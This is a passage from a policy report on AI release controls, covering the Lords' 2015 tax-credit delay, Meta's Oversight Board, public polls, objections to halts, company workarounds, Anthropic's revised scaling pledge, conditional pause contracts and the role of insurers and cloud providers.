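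The Lords came close to losing a different power in October 2015, over regulations that would have cut tax credits, a benefit for low-paid workers and families. The Parliament Acts apply to bills, not regulations, so the Lords could have blocked the cuts outright. They rejected a proposal to do so by 310 votes to 99 and voted instead to postpone their decision until the government had responded to an independent analysis of the cuts and presented a plan to protect existing claimants for at least three years. A month later, the government abandoned the cuts.

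The prime minister, David Cameron, asked Lord Strathclyde, a former Conservative leader of the Lords, how to give the Commons the last word. The Strathclyde Review, published that December, recommended letting the Lords reject regulations once, after which the Commons could overrule them. The next government decided in 2016 not to legislate, but kept the option open in case the Lords went further.

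The conditional delay won a large concession, but it also led the government to consider removing the Lords' veto over regulations. An AI authority with a weak mandate could reduce the risk of losing its own power by publishing what it won't use that power for, such as reopening a question that legislators have already settled. It would have to avoid ruling out too much, because the Lords give way on the grounds that voters chose the government's programme, and that reason doesn't apply to a fault in a particular model.

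### Meta's Oversight Board

A board that an AI company creates for itself has a harder problem, because its mandate comes from the company it is supposed to restrain. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has tested such an arrangement the longest. Its Oversight Board, made up of about 20 outside experts, reviews decisions to remove posts or leave them up, based on Meta's rules and international human rights law.

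Meta must obey the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but it can refuse the Board's broader recommendations, though it must respond to them publicly. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, count more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part.

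In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor and Board member, recalls in Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026), *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?*, that Meta complied with the order although Hun Sen might have thrown Facebook out of the country. Meta refused, however, to follow the Board's recommendation that it suspend his accounts for six months.

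Meta chose the Oversight Board's first four co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other early members. Members serve fixed terms, and the trustees who hold the Board's money cannot dismiss them for how they vote. But Meta decides whether to provide more money. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, and in May 2026 it added $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* reports that Meta had considered ending the funding.

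Several members of the Oversight Board now recommend a version of its model for AI. Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos want companies to set up oversight bodies with irrevocable funding, members who can be removed only for cause, published reasons and the power to make some binding decisions. They think Anthropic's trust falls short of this standard. Its trustees have now appointed a majority of the company's directors, but the trustees serve one-year terms under an agreement that Anthropic has not published. Another member, Nossel, draws on her time at the Board in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) to assess what effective AI oversight would need. In October the Board itself addressed AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

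Meta's Oversight Board has won over some doubters. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied its creation from inside Meta, says senior executives who once tried to kill it have come to value it because it does difficult thinking for them. Yoshino believes its recommendations have changed Meta more than its binding orders have, since many of the orders corrected plain mistakes. Even Douek (2024), a critic, grants in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* that it has achieved meaningful independence and real reforms.

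Other critics think the Board does too little and avoids the most important questions. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* points out that the Board was issuing only 12 to 16 decisions a year, and that it cannot review how Meta ranks posts or handles political advertising. *The Meta Oversight Board's First Term* argues that the Board's desire for influence has led it to seek consensus instead of addressing the hardest questions, which Meta set it up to answer. Chu (2026), in *The Role of Quasi Judicial Oversight*, considers the Board less legitimate than the dispute bodies that need formal certification under the EU's Digital Services Act.

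The critics' best evidence comes from January 2025, when Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hate speech without consulting the Board. A coalition of more than 250 groups and experts urged the Board's members to resign together, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The Board had no power to delay the change. It could write a general opinion on the policy only if Meta asked for one, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*. It could, however, postpone its own rulings in four open cases and use those cases to question Meta about the new rules.

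Critics also suspect that the Board protects Meta from regulation by making the company look accountable. Yoshino replies that he has seen no evidence of this, and that the EU still passed its law on online platforms. That is a fair point about Europe, but nobody can know what American legislators would have done without the Board.

Meta's record shows that board members can judge independently while the company funds the board, and that the company will obey them on small matters even when this somewhat harms its interests. But it gives little reason to expect an AI company to let such a board delay its main product, because the release of a frontier model is much more like the policy change of 2025 than a dispute over one post. The 75 per cent figure is also weak evidence, because it counts a minor clarification the same as a costly reform.

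Rival platforms never joined the Oversight Board. Yoshino says they saw it as controlled by Meta, worried about confidentiality and could read its published opinions for free. He would have all the companies pay for it from the beginning if he were starting again. The Board has since tested ten AI models for political bias, but Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that it has no formal way to influence the companies that make them.

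### What the public says about delay

A body without a strong legal mandate can still be hard to defy if the public supports it. Polls in 2025 found large majorities for caution:

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Should the law require developers to prove that AI systems are safe before release? | 87% in favour |
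| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first? | 80% for the rules, 9% for speed |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, should developers build superhuman AI? | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

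ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for stricter control of AI, and few people will tell a pollster that they oppose requiring proof of safety. The Gallup question is the most useful because it includes a drawback, but it is about slower development in general. Someone who supports that might still be angry if a product they use at work became unavailable for three weeks, as Fable 5 did.

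All three polls predate the incidents of summer 2026, which probably increased support for controls. The Democrats' victory in that November's elections is weak evidence of how voters view any particular power to delay, because they had many other reasons for their choice.

### The objections to release controls

Opponents of release controls fear that officials will use them to reward their friends. Marc Andreessen, an investor in AI start-ups, said in 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him not to fund such companies because two or three large ones would work closely with the government. That is his account of a private meeting, but the fear is reasonable, since a delay at the wrong moment can let a competitor take the market. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would make favouritism harder to hide. Refusing to pass a law would not prevent favouritism.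 There was no AI law at the time of the June 2026 halts, which gave officials more discretion.

Critics also worry that large companies want regulation because their small rivals can't afford to comply. JD Vance, the American vice-president, raised this at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and that October David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy". A rule that covers only the most expensive models would spare most start-ups, and a company that can pay for such a training run can also pay for a review. The objection is stronger for developers that publish their models' weights. They would face the strictest holds, since publication can't be undone, and many small companies build their products on those free models.

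A delay also leads to deaths if it holds up a medical advance, and Andreessen has compared slowing AI to murder. This harm counts against long halts when testers are finding nothing. However, a hold can exempt some users. When the government partly lifted its controls on Mythos 5, organisations that defend critical infrastructure regained access first, and an authority could make a similar exception for medical researchers. That would preserve much of the medical benefit, provided the authority chose the recipients by published rules.

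The most influential objection in Washington is that China would not delay its own AI development. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. A hold on release does less damage to that lead than he implied, because the company can keep using the model and training its successor, though it can still lose foreign customers to a Chinese product. A halt in training would reduce the lead more. If American companies were six months ahead, a 30-day halt that covered only them would use up about a sixth of the lead.

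Agreement with China would remove much of the problem, though Amodei considers the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that rivals have checked each other before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect their missile sites. Inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a data centre is doing, so an AI agreement would need better ways to monitor training than now exist.

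### Ways around a halt

A company that dislikes a rule may argue that the rule doesn't apply, or move the work somewhere else. Uber did both in December 2016. It began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required, arguing that the cars weren't legally autonomous because a person sat behind the wheel. California revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved its fleet to Arizona, where the governor welcomed it. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

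An AI company can move a training run to another country by renting chips there, without relocating any employees. A rule tied to sales is harder to escape, because a company that wants British or European customers has to satisfy the authority there wherever it trained the model. The company can still give up those customers for a while, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new model from the EU because of what it called unpredictable regulation.

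Companies also disagree about what counts as a release. In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without the safety document that normally accompanies a model, explaining that the release was "experimental". It published the document some weeks later. If a waiting period applied only to a "general" release, a company could avoid it by offering a "preview" to a hundred million people. The law should therefore define a release by how many outsiders can use the model and what they can do with it.

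A hold on release also gives the company a reason to use the model more internally, for example in research on the next one. A company could instead publish the weights before the authority can act. To prevent this, the duty to give notice has to begin well before the model is finished, and the penalty has to outweigh the advantage of publishing early.

The simplest way to avoid a delay under a voluntary scheme is not to take part. Meta refused in July 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company can also take part but reinterpret its promise. When OpenAI announced its outside evaluators, it did not mention Altman's stronger September pledge, and thezvi reads the omission as an apparent retreat.

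### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic's safety policy shows how competition can weaken a company's voluntary promise. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training alone. OpenAI had added a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous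 system without comparable safeguards.

Kaplan's reasoning is sound if a rival would build the same dangerous model at the same time. But the company that wants to continue also judges how close its rivals are. If every company in a tight race adopted this exception, each could correctly say that it had no significant lead, and none would have to stop.

Anthropic was still willing to stop after the change, and paused some training later in 2026, but it no longer had a promise that critics could hold it to. The financial pressure has also grown. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and a company with commitments that large needs revenue from new models to meet them.

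### Promises that bind only when others join

One remedy is a contract that takes effect only after enough companies have signed. For illustration, suppose four companies have equally advanced models. Each company that pauses reduces a shared danger by an amount worth 5 to every company. Pausing costs a company 10 if all four pause, but 25 if any rival continues and takes its customers. The net results are:

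| Companies that pause | Result for each that pauses | Result for each that continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | −20 | 5 |
| Two | −15 | 10 |
| Three | −10 | 15 |
| All four | 10 | – |

All four companies would be better off if they paused together, but none would pause alone. A public promise isn't enough, because a company that breaks its promise while the other three keep theirs gets a payoff of 15 instead of 10. A contract that takes effect only when all four have signed solves the problem, as long as the penalty for breaking it is greater than the 5 a company would gain. A company can sign safely because it doesn't have to pause until the other three have signed too, and if it refuses, nobody pauses.

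If a contract to delay needed only three of the four companies to sign, each would prefer to be the one that didn't. But requiring all four signatures lets any company block the contract, including one that expects to win the race or doesn't believe in the danger. Rivals who agree to hold back products may also break competition law unless a government authorises the agreement.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, dealt well with countries that stayed out. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Members then had to restrict trade in the chemicals with non-members, which made staying out expensive. An AI agreement could likewise take effect only once its signatories held a set share of advanced computing, and its members could refuse to supply chips or cloud services to companies that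 stayed out.

As a first step, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing who can stop a model and how long its checks take. This step is easier because it reveals little to competitors, but publication alone does not change the loss of 20 in the table.

### Conditions set by insurers, cloud providers and customers

Businesses could also make safety checks a condition of dealing with AI companies. Insurers have done this before. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). The association became the first TÜV, one of the bodies that now inspect cars and many other products in Germany. An AI insurer could similarly refuse to cover a release until an inspector had approved it.

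Insurers learned which boilers were dangerous because boilers exploded often. Nobody has comparable figures for AI catastrophes, and the largest losses could exceed what any insurer can pay. In 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. An exclusion leaves a company bearing its own risk with no insurer to inspect it, so insurers are more likely to impose useful conditions if the law requires frontier developers to carry insurance.

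Whoever pays the inspector can also affect the findings. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, an auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and overlooked signs of its fraud. The same concern applies to the small nonprofits that evaluate AI models. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says these nonprofits need a workable way to fund themselves.

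Cloud providers have more immediate power over AI companies because they can cut off their access to computers. But some providers also invest in the companies they would have to restrict. Amazon reported the weakness in Fable 5 although it stood to lose money, which suggests a provider will sometimes act against its short-term interest. But it reported the weakness to the government, and if it made such decisions alone, its access to chips would give it great power over competitors. An independent body should therefore set the conditions for cutting off access, and the provider should only apply them.

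A large customer can demand an outside review in its contract, and governments are among the largest. But governments may also press for fewer restrictions. For example, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company refused to lift its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.
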